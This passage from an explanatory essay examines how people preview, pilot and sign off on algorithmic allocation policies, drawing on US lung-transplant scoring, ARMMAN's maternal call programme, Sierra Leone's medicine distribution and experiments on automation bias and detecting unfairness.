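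Modellers often test a simulation by running the old rule and comparing the results with history, but that check would have missed this mistake. The simulated share for type O patients under the old rule was 45.6%, close to the real share of 45.8% just before the change. The old rule favoured identical blood types, which probably limited the flaw's effect. The flaw became serious only under the new rule, which had no history to compare with. Counting the simulated transplants between incompatible blood types would have exposed it at once.

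Previews of call policies can leave out a rule in the same way. SAHELI waits 12 weeks before calling the same woman again, but Jain and colleagues' simulation seems to have had no such gap. The hand-written reward shut out 388 high-risk women, apparently because it gave the others repeat calls. With a 12-week gap, the 710 calls would have to go to 710 different women, which is enough to cover all 597 high-risk women. A manager using a preview without the gap might reject this reward for a fault it would mostly not have in practice.

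### The amendment and its effects

OPTN moved quickly once it had the July figures, opening a two-week public consultation on 24 August instead of the usual 45 days or more. According to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, the board approved an amendment on 22 September and it took effect on 27 September. That was 11 weeks after the committee saw the figures, but more than six months after the original rule began. Type O patients received 601 transplants in that rule's first six months, compared with 646 in the six months before (Medical Xpress, 2024).

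The second preview was more careful than the first. The committee's leaders compared 11 ways of awarding the points, using two kinds of analysis. One was a corrected simulation, which still relied on data from earlier patients and earlier patterns of accepting offers. The other took real lists of patients from March to July 2023, reordered them under each proposed score, and assumed that the lung would go to whoever now held the position at which a hospital had accepted it. This second analysis used current data but could not account for hospitals changing their behaviour. The chosen option raised type O patients' blood-type points from 0.455 to the full 5, and both analyses indicated that it would let these patients get transplants before they became so sick.

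Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about six months before the amendment with about six months after it. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%). After allowing for differences such as urgency and height, it was still the lowest of any blood type, at about half the rate type A patients had before the amendment.

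They also estimated that if the amended score had applied from the start, type O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and 4 to 5 fewer deaths. Patients with types A and B would have had about 5 more deaths, leaving total deaths at about 105. The faulty forecast seems to have changed which patients died rather than how many, so a committee that monitored only total deaths would have had no reason to act.

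The amendment also changed how much height affected transplant rates, although it did not mention height. Before the amendment, patients 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of patients 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.42. The change happened to reduce a disparity, but Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one part of a combined score alters the influence of all the other parts, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

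By September 2025, patients of every blood type were getting transplants at a higher rate than before continuous distribution, according to OPTN (2025). The increase was smaller for type O, so a relative disparity remained.

Other parts of the 2021 forecast were more accurate. The table compares them with HRSA's three-month figures for distance, from *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, and its first-year figures, from *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*.

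| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Type O share of transplants | 45.6% → 51.1% | 45.8% → 35.4% (three months) |
| Median distance from donor, nautical miles | 195 → 353 | 193 → 344 (three months) |
| Overall transplant rate | down 10% | up 16% (first year) |
| Deaths on the waiting list | number down 40% | rate down 29% (first year, including patients removed as too sick) |

The distance forecast was very accurate. The forecast for the overall transplant rate was in the wrong direction, at least partly because the simulation used a fixed set of past donors, while the actual number of transplants grew by 11.2% in the first six months. Deaths fell as predicted, though probably by less, and the forecast and actual measures are not quite the same. A simulation can therefore be reliable on one question and badly wrong on another, so its accuracy on distance would have been a poor reason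 to trust its figures for blood type.

The argument over previewing changes to lung allocation continues. Public comments in 2026 on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* concern a board vote in November 2025 to alter the score again. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which opposes the change, wants OPTN to complete what it calls "omitted clinical modeling". The trade magazine RT reports on a modelling study of a recent amendment that gives more weight to distance, which estimates that the amendment may displace nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients.

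### What an approver should see

A useful preview would give ranges that allow for errors in the estimates as well as for luck. One way to produce them is to draw a new sample of women from the records, with some women appearing more than once and others not at all, and estimate the transition probabilities again. The software then simulates the proposed policy under the new estimates, keeping the policy fixed, and repeats the whole process a few hundred times. This also makes the preview less dependent on the estimates used to produce the policy. Resampling would not have caught the blood-type mistake, which was in the software itself, so the preview should also list the programme's firm rules and count how often the simulated policy broke each one.

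The approver also needs to know which groups would lose, including any that the directive didn't mention. Here is an invented preview for moving calls to high-risk women, with groups also divided by language. The ranges account for the number of calls on record but assume that the women's behaviour without calls is known.

| Group | Calls on record, old policy | Calls forecast, new policy | Change in weeks of listening |
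|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, Marathi | 170 | 360 | +32 to +58 |
| High-risk, other languages | 12 | 200 | +8 to +96 |
| Low-risk, Marathi | 400 | 110 | −101 to −73 |
| Low-risk, other languages | 128 | 40 | −34 to −19 |
| All women | 710 | 710 | about −80 to +30 |

The best single guess for the total is a loss of about 25 weeks of listening, but the range includes both no loss and a loss three times as large. A manager who saw only the single guess might decide whether helping high-risk women is worth losing 25 weeks, without knowing how uncertain that figure is.

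Most of that uncertainty comes from the second row. The new policy would make 200 calls to high-risk women who speak other languages, but the forecast for them is based on only 12 calls made under the old policy. If 4 of those 12 women listened the following week, the true success rate could plausibly be from 14% to 61%. The preview should mark this group as largely outside the data. If the old policy had made no calls to these women, the software could still estimate a rate using data from Marathi speakers, but it would be better to leave the cell blank.

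## Staged rollout and the decision to approve

When a preview has a blank cell, the manager can still approve the new policy for a limited number of women, see what happens, and decide about the rest later. Sign-off then becomes a series of approval gates, points where a named person or body must agree before the policy goes further. Each gate is useful only if the approver has evidence that wasn't available at the previous one.

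### The evidence for each stage

Zhao arranges this evidence as a ladder with six rungs. The lowest three concern past data: whether the problem setup makes sense for patients, whether the records can support a comparison, and how much better the new policy would have done (which off-policy evaluation estimates). The upper three are stress tests, studies in real use, and monitoring after launch. The higher rungs depend on the lower ones but don't replace them. For example, a successful pilot can't show that the programme was right to maximise listening.

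Zhao sets no pass marks. The table applies the ladder to a programme like mMitra and suggests grounds for rejection.

| Stage | Question | What the approver should demand | Grounds for rejecting or sending back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Would the new policy have done better, and can the records show it? | Who chose the objective; past calls per group; two kinds of estimate; a comparison with a simple rota | Most of the forecast gain comes from groups with hardly any past calls |
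| Stress tests | How wrong can the assumptions be before the policy stops being worthwhile? | Results by group with weaker call effects, fewer callers and different rewards | A small, plausible change reverses who benefits |
| Silent run | Does the software work on this week's data? | The new lists next to the current ones | The lists break a firm rule, or group shares differ widely from the preview |
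| Limited pilot | Do people benefit when staff use it? | A randomly chosen comparison group and a log of overrides | A group does worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand |
| Wider use | Does it go on working? | Regular figures by group, a named owner and a way back to the old policy | The figures cross a limit fixed beforehand |

A stress test is meant to find the point at which a policy stops being worthwhile. Suppose a call to a low-risk woman adds 0.30 weeks of listening, and ARMMAN values a week of listening by a high-risk woman 1.5 times as much. Moving the call to a high-risk woman is then worthwhile if it adds more than 0.30 ÷ 1.5 = 0.20 weeks. If the plausible range for high-risk Marathi speakers is 0.22 to 0.35, the change passes. For high-risk women who speak other languages, with only a few calls on record, the range might be 0.05 to 0.45, which is too wide to show whether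 the change would be worthwhile.

Zhao argues that uncertainty like this should affect decisions, for example by leading people to collect more data or limit where the policy applies. Approving the change for Marathi speakers and making everyone else wait would be a mistake here. The other women have few records because the old policy seldom called them, so requiring equal certainty for every group would prolong the neglect. It would be better to start the pilot with the women who don't speak Marathi.

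The pilot follows a silent run, in which the software draws up its list from live data every week while staff keep using the old one. *DEPLOYR* describes how Stanford Health Care ran several prediction models this way inside its working records system. At ARMMAN, a silent run could count how many women on the new list had already given birth or had received a call in the past 12 weeks. A silent run would probably also have exposed the mistake in the lung forecast, since the live software screened out incompatible donors. But it can't show how a call affects women whom only the new policy would choose, since nobody calls them during the run.

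A pilot can show that, provided it measures something it is big enough to detect. In Jain and colleagues' simulation, moving up to 30 calls a week raised high-risk women's listening by 0.3%. If half of them listen in a typical week, that is a rise of 0.15 percentage points. By the usual rule of thumb, a trial needs about

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

women in each group, where p is the share who listen and d is the difference to detect. That comes to roughly 1.8 million women per group if the trial looks at one week. Averaging over ten weeks could reduce the number to about 180,000 at best, still far more than ARMMAN could enrol in a pilot. The effect on the women who get calls is much easier to measure. If a call raises the chance of listening from 5% to 25%, as it does for Bhavna, about 50 called women and 50 similar uncalled ones would be enough. A manager who asks a small pilot whether high-risk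 women as a whole are listening more will get "no significant difference" whether the policy works or not.

### Medicines in Sierra Leone

The best-documented staged rollout of an allocation policy is for medicines in Sierra Leone, which has offered free care to pregnant women and to children under five since 2010. Its National Medical Supplies Agency sends out the medicines, most of them donated, once a quarter. Until 2023, the agency divided the stock among 16 districts, which then divided it among their hospitals and clinics. A spreadsheet estimated each facility's needs from its average use over the previous three months, so it didn't account for seasonal diseases such as malaria. Because the estimates didn't match what facilities needed, district pharmacists often made large changes to them. According to agency officials, about 42% of what facilities requested never arrived. Some clinics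 ran out while others had medicines expiring on the shelf.

Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, describe the replacement, which they built with the agency. It is not a restless bandit. For each of 36 products, a model forecasts the demand D at every facility for the next quarter. The software then chooses the allocations a to make the expected shortage as small as possible:

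minimise the expected value of Σ max(D − s − a, 0), subject to Σ a ≤ b,

where s is what the facility already has and b is the central stock. A clinic that needs 100 doses and has 30 should get about 70. If it gets 90, the extra 20 can't go to a clinic that would have used them. As with SAHELI's R(s) = s, the formula contains a value judgement: a missing dose counts the same at a city hospital and at a village health post.

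Poor districts tend to have the worst records, so a model trained only on records could underestimate their needs. To counter this, the researchers used satellite and census data to estimate how many people live within reach of each facility, then used those estimates to stabilise the forecasts where records were sparse.

An approver should have been wary of the test on past data, in which the system left 98% less demand unmet than the spreadsheet did. If the share of patients' demand that went unmet was the same as the share of requests that went unfilled, 42%, a 98% cut would raise the use of medicines from 58 units in every 100 demanded to about 99, an increase of 71%. Use rose by 19% in the pilot, which on the same assumption means that unmet demand fell by about a quarter. The comparison is rough, because requests are not the same as patients' needs and the test assumed a smaller central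 stock than usual, but the gap is still a good reason not to go straight from past data to national use.

In May 2023 the government adopted the system in 5 of the 16 districts, chosen at random, for the June to August quarter. It first set the amounts for the other 11 districts by the usual method, and the five shared what was left. The researchers trained policymakers and front-line staff in two sessions and kept the familiar spreadsheet format. Agency management and the district pharmaceutical managers reviewed the allocations before they became final and could change any of them.

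Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities in the five pilot districts with 746 elsewhere. They weighted the 746 so that their average use of medicines followed the same course as in the pilot districts before the change, then measured how far the two groups diverged afterwards. Patients in the pilot districts received an estimated 19% more of the allocated medicines than they otherwise would have. The published standard error implies a 95% range of about 4% to 34%. The true range is probably wider, because whole districts were selected at random rather than individual facilities, and facilities in one district share a pharmacist, roads and outbreaks.

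The estimate is also reliable only if the pilot districts' leftover share was not unusually large. One check helps address this by comparing the 36 products with others that the country distributed by existing methods, in both the pilot and the national rollout. It shows an 18% increase. The finding that the system got more medicine to patients therefore seems fairly solid, though the size of the increase is uncertain and nobody measured whether patients were healthier.

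### What the government knew when it expanded

The government extended the system to all public facilities from the third quarter of 2023. Chung and colleagues attribute this to high compliance, support from those involved and "early indications of improved efficiency". The 19% estimate can't have been one of the reasons, because it uses data from that same quarter. Deliveries to clinics finished in mid-July in two of the districts and at the end of July in the other three, where a presidential election had caused delays. If the next quarter's allocation took effect in September, the later districts had received their medicines about a month earlier.

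Expanding everywhere at once was a reasonable gamble. The old method was failing, the new one cost $30 a month in server fees, and the agency could have gone back to the spreadsheet the following quarter. Waiting would have left patients in 11 districts with a worse supply. But the expansion removed the comparison group, so the agency could never learn from the pilot whether the gain would last. Adding four randomly chosen districts each quarter would have preserved a comparison for two more quarters, but it would have delayed the benefit for some districts. As it turned out, the agency made no allocation in the fourth quarter because donors had sent too little to distribute.

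The system now covers an estimated 2 million women and children, and the government owns and runs it.

### Good recommendations or light review

Staff changed very little of what the system recommended. Chung and colleagues used pharmacists' documents and delivery invoices to compare recommended and actual quantities. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average difference was 0.109 in Pujehun, 0.073 in Kono, 0.039 in Karene, 0.028 in Falaba and 0.000 in Tonkolili.

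Pharmacists may have stopped making corrections because the recommendations were good and needed fewer of them. They had been overruling the spreadsheet for years, so they were willing to correct a tool. The increase in medicines used also supports this favourable explanation.

The other explanation is that the pharmacists did not check the quantities closely. With about 62 facilities per district and 36 products, each pharmacist had some 2,200 quantities to check. In Tonkolili, almost none changed. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that people may hesitate to overrule a system for fear that it will prove right. These pharmacists were also working with a new tool that their own management had reviewed. Chung and colleagues attribute the larger differences in Kono and Pujehun mainly to logistical and communication problems,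 so even those may not reflect anyone's judgement.

Both explanations may be true. Pharmacists who find a tool's figures sensible will naturally check them less, which does harm only in a quarter when the figures are wrong. The overlap figure isn't enough to show whether this is happening, partly because it is an average. A pharmacist who cut 20 of the 2,200 quantities to zero would change it by only about 0.01, though those 20 might be the most important ones. A log of each change and the reason for it would be more useful. Planners did give some reasons, such as out-of-date data or the need for a larger reserve of an item, but Chung and colleagues don't count them.

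The researchers estimate practically the same effect on use where districts followed the recommendations as in their main result, with estimates of 0.115 and 0.116 standard deviations. They report the effect in those districts as a 37% rise, almost double the main result, because they converted the two estimates into percentages in different ways. The 37% is an average of separate percentages for each product. An approver shouldn't take it as evidence that overriding did harm or as a reason to discourage overrides.

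### Who gained from the new allocations

The agency wanted to favour hospitals and larger health centres, and these gained most:

| Facilities | Share of all facilities studied | Estimated change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | 20% | +36% |
| Smaller | 80% | +10% (could be chance) |
| Rural (more than a quarter of a mile from a town) | 92% | +19% |
| Urban | 8% | +24% (could be chance) |
| Ran out of something at least once since 2020 | 77% | +32% |

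Chung and colleagues conclude that the system probably improved equity, based on the results for rural facilities and for those that had run out before. The shares in the middle column, calculated from the number of observations in each group, weaken that conclusion. Because 92% of facilities are rural, the rural result is almost the same as the overall result. The facilities that had run out before make up 77% of the total, which is too broad a group to be a good measure of the worst served.

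The published table has no row for the 23% of facilities that had never run out. If the pilot districts had the same mix of facilities, the average for this group must have been close to zero or negative for the overall result to be 19%. That would make sense, since giving more of a fixed stock to clinics that run short leaves less for the rest, and the well-stocked ones may have been wasting the surplus. Still, an approver should see this kind of unintended shift before deciding.

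The result for small health posts, which deserves the most attention, is compatible with either a gain as large as the average or a slight loss. The researchers suggest that small posts have problems that medicines can't solve, and on one visit they found a post that had been closed for two days. But a system that learns from past use will forecast low demand at a post that is often closed, and will send it less. If the post later gets a second nurse, its supplies may take some time to match the new demand.

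### SAHELI's trials

ARMMAN's system had more trials than Sierra Leone's, though several of them came after the decision to use it.

| | First trial (2021) | Decision-focused trial | Health survey (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23,003 | 9,000 | 34,453 |
| Groups | AI ranking; rota; no extra calls | Two AI rankings; no calls | AI ranking; no calls |
| Calls | About 225 a week in each called group, for 7 weeks | 300 a week in each called group, for 6 weeks | About one woman in three in the AI group who was still active |
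| Result | Decline in listening 32% smaller than with no calls | 31% smaller with the newer ranking, 10% with the older | Better answers to 3 of 23 questions |

In the first trial, Mate and colleagues assigned the women to groups at random, and the callers didn't know which group a woman was in. They measured the decline in listening by adding up, week by week, how many fewer women were listening than at the start. The total was 1,944 in the group without extra calls. With the same number of calls, the AI ranking prevented 622 of these losses, and a rota that called women in order of enrolment prevented 101.

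The difference between the AI ranking and no calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044). But ARMMAN already had people to make calls, so the practical choice was between the ranking and the rota. The evidence for a difference between those two was weaker (p = 0.098). If they were equally good, a gap that large would still turn up about one time in ten. Mate and colleagues count this as significant by a looser standard than usual, and they then began handing the system over to ARMMAN.

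Weekly use started in April 2022, between the January and May field studies, neither of which found a significant effect. If the January result was available by then, ARMMAN was approving a system that had succeeded once and failed once. Verma and colleagues' review of the five-year project describes the successful trials but gives no results for these two studies. Anyone who relied on the review alone would think the system's record was better than it was. For this reason, Zhao asks researchers to publish failed rollouts and rejected policies.

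The trial of 9,000 women was more encouraging, since decision-focused learning prevented about three times as much of the decline as the older method. But a group of 3,000 received 300 calls a week for six weeks, or 60 calls for every 100 women, while in the ordinary programme ARMMAN could reach about one in five. The trial shows that the newer ranking is better when calls are fairly plentiful, and its advantage may differ when they are scarce.

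Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, report that the calls also improved mothers' health behaviour. They highlight three of the 23 questions in the telephone survey: the two on iron and calcium tablets, and one on what the baby weighed at birth. There are several reasons for doubt:

- With 23 questions and a threshold of 5%, about one would come out significant by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and the best of the three results, for birth weight, was 0.008.
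- The three results come from the first two of three monthly cohorts. In the third there was no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that women in that cohort were already listening more, which is plausible, but they found the explanation after seeing the data.
- In the called group, they surveyed only women who had answered the live call, 3,469 of the 4,495 selected. The comparison group had no such filter, because nobody had rung those women. Women who pick up the phone to a health worker may well be more careful about their tablets too. The researchers matched the two groups on their Whittle indices, and everyone compared had answered the survey call, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

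By the time of the survey, ARMMAN had been using the system for two years. The survey compared live calls with no calls and had no group called by rota, so it supports continuing the calls more than it supports using the AI.

### Hospital committees

Hospitals that use prediction tools have set up more formal approval processes than either of these programmes. According to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*, a committee at Duke Health in North Carolina, with three specialised subcommittees, reviews every algorithm that helps to guide care and keeps monitoring it in use. Duke Health also keeps a register of these algorithms. A tool has to pass a checkpoint before each new phase. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes how a tool is first tested on past data and then put through a silent evaluation before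 anyone acts on its output.

It is hard to find out how often such committees say no. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, report that Duke was managing 52 models, but that count doesn't show how many the committee sent back or stopped. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* gives a fuller count for another large health system, whose committee oversaw ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy across nine applications. The retirements don't count as rejections, because the paper uses the term for removing a tool that the hospital no longer needs.

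One refusal against ten deployments has the same two possible explanations as the pharmacists' few changes. Developers may drop weak tools before the committee sees them, or improve them after informal comments, in which case the approval requirement works even with few refusals. Or the committee may approve nearly everything. A committee could help outsiders judge by publishing how many proposals it returned, what changes it asked for and how many proposals were never resubmitted.

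Committees can also set approval thresholds in advance. *AEGIS* proposes using numerical thresholds to choose among four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, refer to clinicians, or reject. In a test on sepsis prediction, successive versions of a model triggered all four. One version got only conditional approval because the data differed between hospitals, and another was referred to clinicians because it did worse than a fixed benchmark. Fixed thresholds make it harder to relax the standard for a popular project, but they cover only what someone thought to measure. For example, a threshold on total deaths would have allowed the lung rule that harmed type O patients.

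Options between approval and rejection, such as a staged rollout, matter most for allocation policies because the old policy stays in force while the committee deliberates. If the only choices are to approve or reject, a reviewer with modest doubts about a policy that is probably better than the old one will tend to approve it.

### Who should sign

*Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* recommends that an approval gate record the decision, the reviewer, the evidence, the conditions and any later override. For ARMMAN, an invented example might read:

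The service call manager and the medical director approve a ten-week pilot of the new reward with 1,000 randomly chosen women. The pilot stops if any language group's share of calls falls below half its share of eligible women over four weeks. Any change to the reward or the prediction model needs new approval.

In Sierra Leone, the model retrains itself on new data every quarter, so the rule in use is no longer quite the one management approved in 2023. Retraining is sensible for a forecast, but somebody should decide how far the rule can change before it needs approving again.

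The programme manager has to sign, because the manager knows what the service is for and will have to live with the result. But the manager has usually written the directive, and so is a poor choice as the only signatory. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner and an oversight body with clinical, data, safety, privacy and legal expertise. A charity can't staff a body like that for every change to the reward. It could keep the full group for new objectives and populations, and let two people approve small adjustments within limits the group has set.

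ARMMAN's ethics board approved the health survey, which the researchers also entered in India's clinical trials register. An ethics board can judge the narrower question of whether a study treats its participants properly, including those who get no calls. But such boards are set up to review research, and the allocation policy is still used to choose who gets calls after the study ends.

When a government provides the service, a ministry or public agency has to sign off, since it is accountable to the public for who goes without. Sierra Leone's agency did this for medicines. Ministries can also check the content of a rule. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* describes software that guides health workers through a sick child's consultation. Health ministries approve the clinical rules before programmers build them in, then review feedback from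 pilots and from tests on written cases before the final version. This works well for rules that a doctor can read, but it would be harder with WHIRL's 4,254 rewards, which officials would have to judge by previewing the results.

The women have had the least say. Those in the first trial agreed to receive messages and calls, but none of the published accounts describes anyone asking them how to divide the calls. A group of mothers could compare Asha's and Bhavna's situations and discuss who should get the call, and why, without reading any code. The organisers would have to make an effort to include women like Bhavna, who may not have their own phones to receive the invitation.

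Whoever signs off on an allocation policy must be able to refuse it. EDPS gives the example of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

### What the rules require

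No major set of rules requires policy-level sign-off in the form described here, though several require parts of it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, and the organisation using it must give them the training and authority to do so. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's rights before first using the system, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring approval of a whole policy. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind. A programme in Europe should therefore confirm the current date.

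In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test the high-impact AI they use before deploying it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight, and gave them a year to comply. A separate 2024 health department rule gave federally funded health providers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use in patient care.

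In India, where mMitra operates, the Indian Council of Medical Research published ethical guidelines in 2023 for AI in health research and care. They call for ethics committee review and human oversight of the system. A charity that follows them still has to decide whether the person overseeing the system reviews the names on the list or the rule that produced them.

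## Experiments on whether reviewers notice unfair allocation

Nearly all the experiments study people who review individual names rather than the rule that produces the list. In the usual terms, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these reviewers are "in the loop" because they approve each decision. A person "on the loop" watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. A manager who signs off on a policy is "over the loop", the term for someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

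No published experiment seems to have shown health staff the group statistics of several allocation policies, some of them unfair, and counted how many of the unfair ones the staff caught. Fairness dashboards are the software closest to ARMMAN's tables, but studies of them have not measured this either. *FairSight* (2019) compared a dashboard with Google's What-If tool by giving people who knew machine learning 12 small tasks and checking whether they could point to the relevant information. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023) looked at how machine-learning practitioners explore such a tool. A manager has to be able to find the right number on the screen, but may still not notice that it shows an unfair policy.

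The evidence therefore has to come from related experiments, in which people either review one case at a time or read tables about pay, investments or diagnosis.

### One recommendation at a time

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less as a result. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a nurse misses a dangerous dose because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, as when a nurse gives the wrong dose because the software recommended it, even though information in the patient's chart contradicted it. Green (2022) reviews the research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and finds that experts are prone to both, and that training reduces the problem without removing it.

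Showing people how the system works doesn't reliably help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and one by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were less able to detect and correct a model's errors when the model was transparent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

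In other cases, people have corrected a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of child neglect and abuse by the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years, and staff use the score to help decide which families to investigate. Green cites De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also cites cases in which operators identified a system's mistakes. Green also notes that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate overall, and that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the advice can improve how they use it.

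The Allegheny staff could probably compare a wrong score with other things they knew about the family, which would explain why they did better than laboratory participants, who have little information besides the score. This matters for policy-level review because the manager has no family file to consult.

However, overrides don't always correct mistakes. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrule risk scores that favour release, which keeps more people in jail. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A count of overrides alone, like the one from Sierra Leone, can't show whether review is working.

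### Advice that professionals knew was discriminatory

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

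The researchers assigned each professional to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals knew which AI they had. The researchers told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it put on each trait.

The warning made no difference to how closely the professionals followed the advice. Without the AI, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made their choices less favourable to Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

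Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice, both good and bad, but when it did influence them, they did not filter out the bad advice.

The researchers had told participants about the discrimination, so they had not failed to notice it. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely, so they gave up money if they resisted the discriminatory one. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A manager at ARMMAN whose performance is judged by total listening could likewise know that a group is losing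 out and have a reason to allow it.

Participants in the experiment could not reject the AI they were given, which is the power that matters most in policy-level sign-off. Those who objected to the generic AI could ignore its advice on the twelve pairs of applicants, but could not ask for the fair AI instead. The result is therefore good evidence that correcting a biased system case by case works badly, but much weaker evidence about people who can refuse the system altogether.

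### Reading unfairness off a table

The best experimental support for looking at whole policies is more than thirty years old and concerns salaries. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes several experiments in which students saw data on sex, performance and pay from a made-up company that discriminated in all ten departments. Half the students saw all the data in one large table, while the other half saw it one department at a time. Those with the large table were "much more likely" to spot the discrimination, though Gilbert gives no figure. Cordova (1992), in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*, made the same comparison between aggregate and sequential data.

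A gap in one department might be due to chance or one bad boss. Ten gaps in the same direction are hard to explain that way, but only someone who sees them together can notice the pattern. A reviewer who reads women's files one at a time is in the same position as the students who saw one department at a time.

Some kinds of unfairness are harder to see in a table than others. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* reports an experiment that also used ten departments. People easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex had the lower salary. They had more trouble when the better-qualified sex was paid more, but not by enough to match the gap in qualifications. To apply this to calls, suppose high-risk women are twice as likely as low-risk women to need one, and low-risk women get 10 calls per 100 women. If high-risk women get 8 per 100, most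 reviewers should notice. If they get 12, the table looks as if the policy favours them, although calls in proportion to need would give them 20.

ARMMAN's staff did notice a fault of this harder kind when they objected that mothers at very different levels of risk got similar priority. This is encouraging, but nobody knows what other faults they missed.

It also matters whether the table shows the people selected or the people passed over. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, studied people who see only the accepted or only the rejected candidates from a pool with groups of unequal size. As the title indicates, their judgement depends on which they see. A one-week lottery at ARMMAN would call about 20 high-risk and 51 low-risk women, and a manager who saw only those numbers might think the lottery favoured low-risk women. A manager who saw only the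 numbers passed over, about 577 high-risk and 1,479 low-risk, might think it favoured high-risk women. Printing both sets of numbers, with the rate for each group, takes one extra column.

### Labels, charts and the pull of the existing gap

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) came closer to policy-level review because people chose between whole models using group figures. Each of 1,326 participants chose 48 times between two automated investors. One gave men and women the same return, while the other gave a higher return on average but different returns to men and women. For example, the fair investor might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women.

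Participants chose the fair investor 49.8% of the time when they read the figures as text and 34.8% of the time when they saw bar charts. In a follow-up with 410 people, the difference slightly reversed (41.0% for text, 42.7% for charts). The follow-up used only two sizes of gap, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a poor basis for banning bar charts from a dashboard.

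A warning label had a more consistent effect. In a third experiment, all 209 participants saw bar charts, some of which carried a warning that one investor was "unfair to a specific gender".

| Warning | Chose the fair investor |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| On the biased investor | 54.2% |
| On the fair investor, wrongly | 25.4% |

The correct figures were on the screen in all three cases, but people trusted a false sentence over them. This is automation bias in a new setting. A programme that adds automatic fairness warnings to its tables should expect reviewers to follow incorrect warnings too.

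These percentages do not measure how many participants noticed the bias, because someone who sees it may still prefer the higher return. Self-interest clearly played a part. Among participants investing for themselves, 17.3% of men and 26.1% of women chose the fair investor when the bias favoured their own sex, compared with 49.6% of men and 68.5% of women when it went against them.

The nearest experiment with a health setting asked people what they considered fair. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave 85 people, most of them with some knowledge of machine learning, a series of imaginary cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three possible systems for use with both groups, on a scale from 1 (most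 unfair) to 7 (most fair):

- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% for both
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

Where the separate models differed like this, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. This is odd because the first system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The lead over the first system was statistically weak, but participants clearly did not favour closing the gap. Tong and colleagues think that participants took the original figures as a reference point and assumed that the gap reflected how hard the task was for each group. When the group with better results also had far more training data, the preference for keeping the gap was no longer clear.

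A manager who compares a new policy with the old one has a similar reference point. If the old policy gave few calls to women who don't speak Marathi, a small increase can look generous. A preview that lists each group's past calls would at least give the manager a reason to ask whether the gap between groups comes from the women themselves or from the data.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

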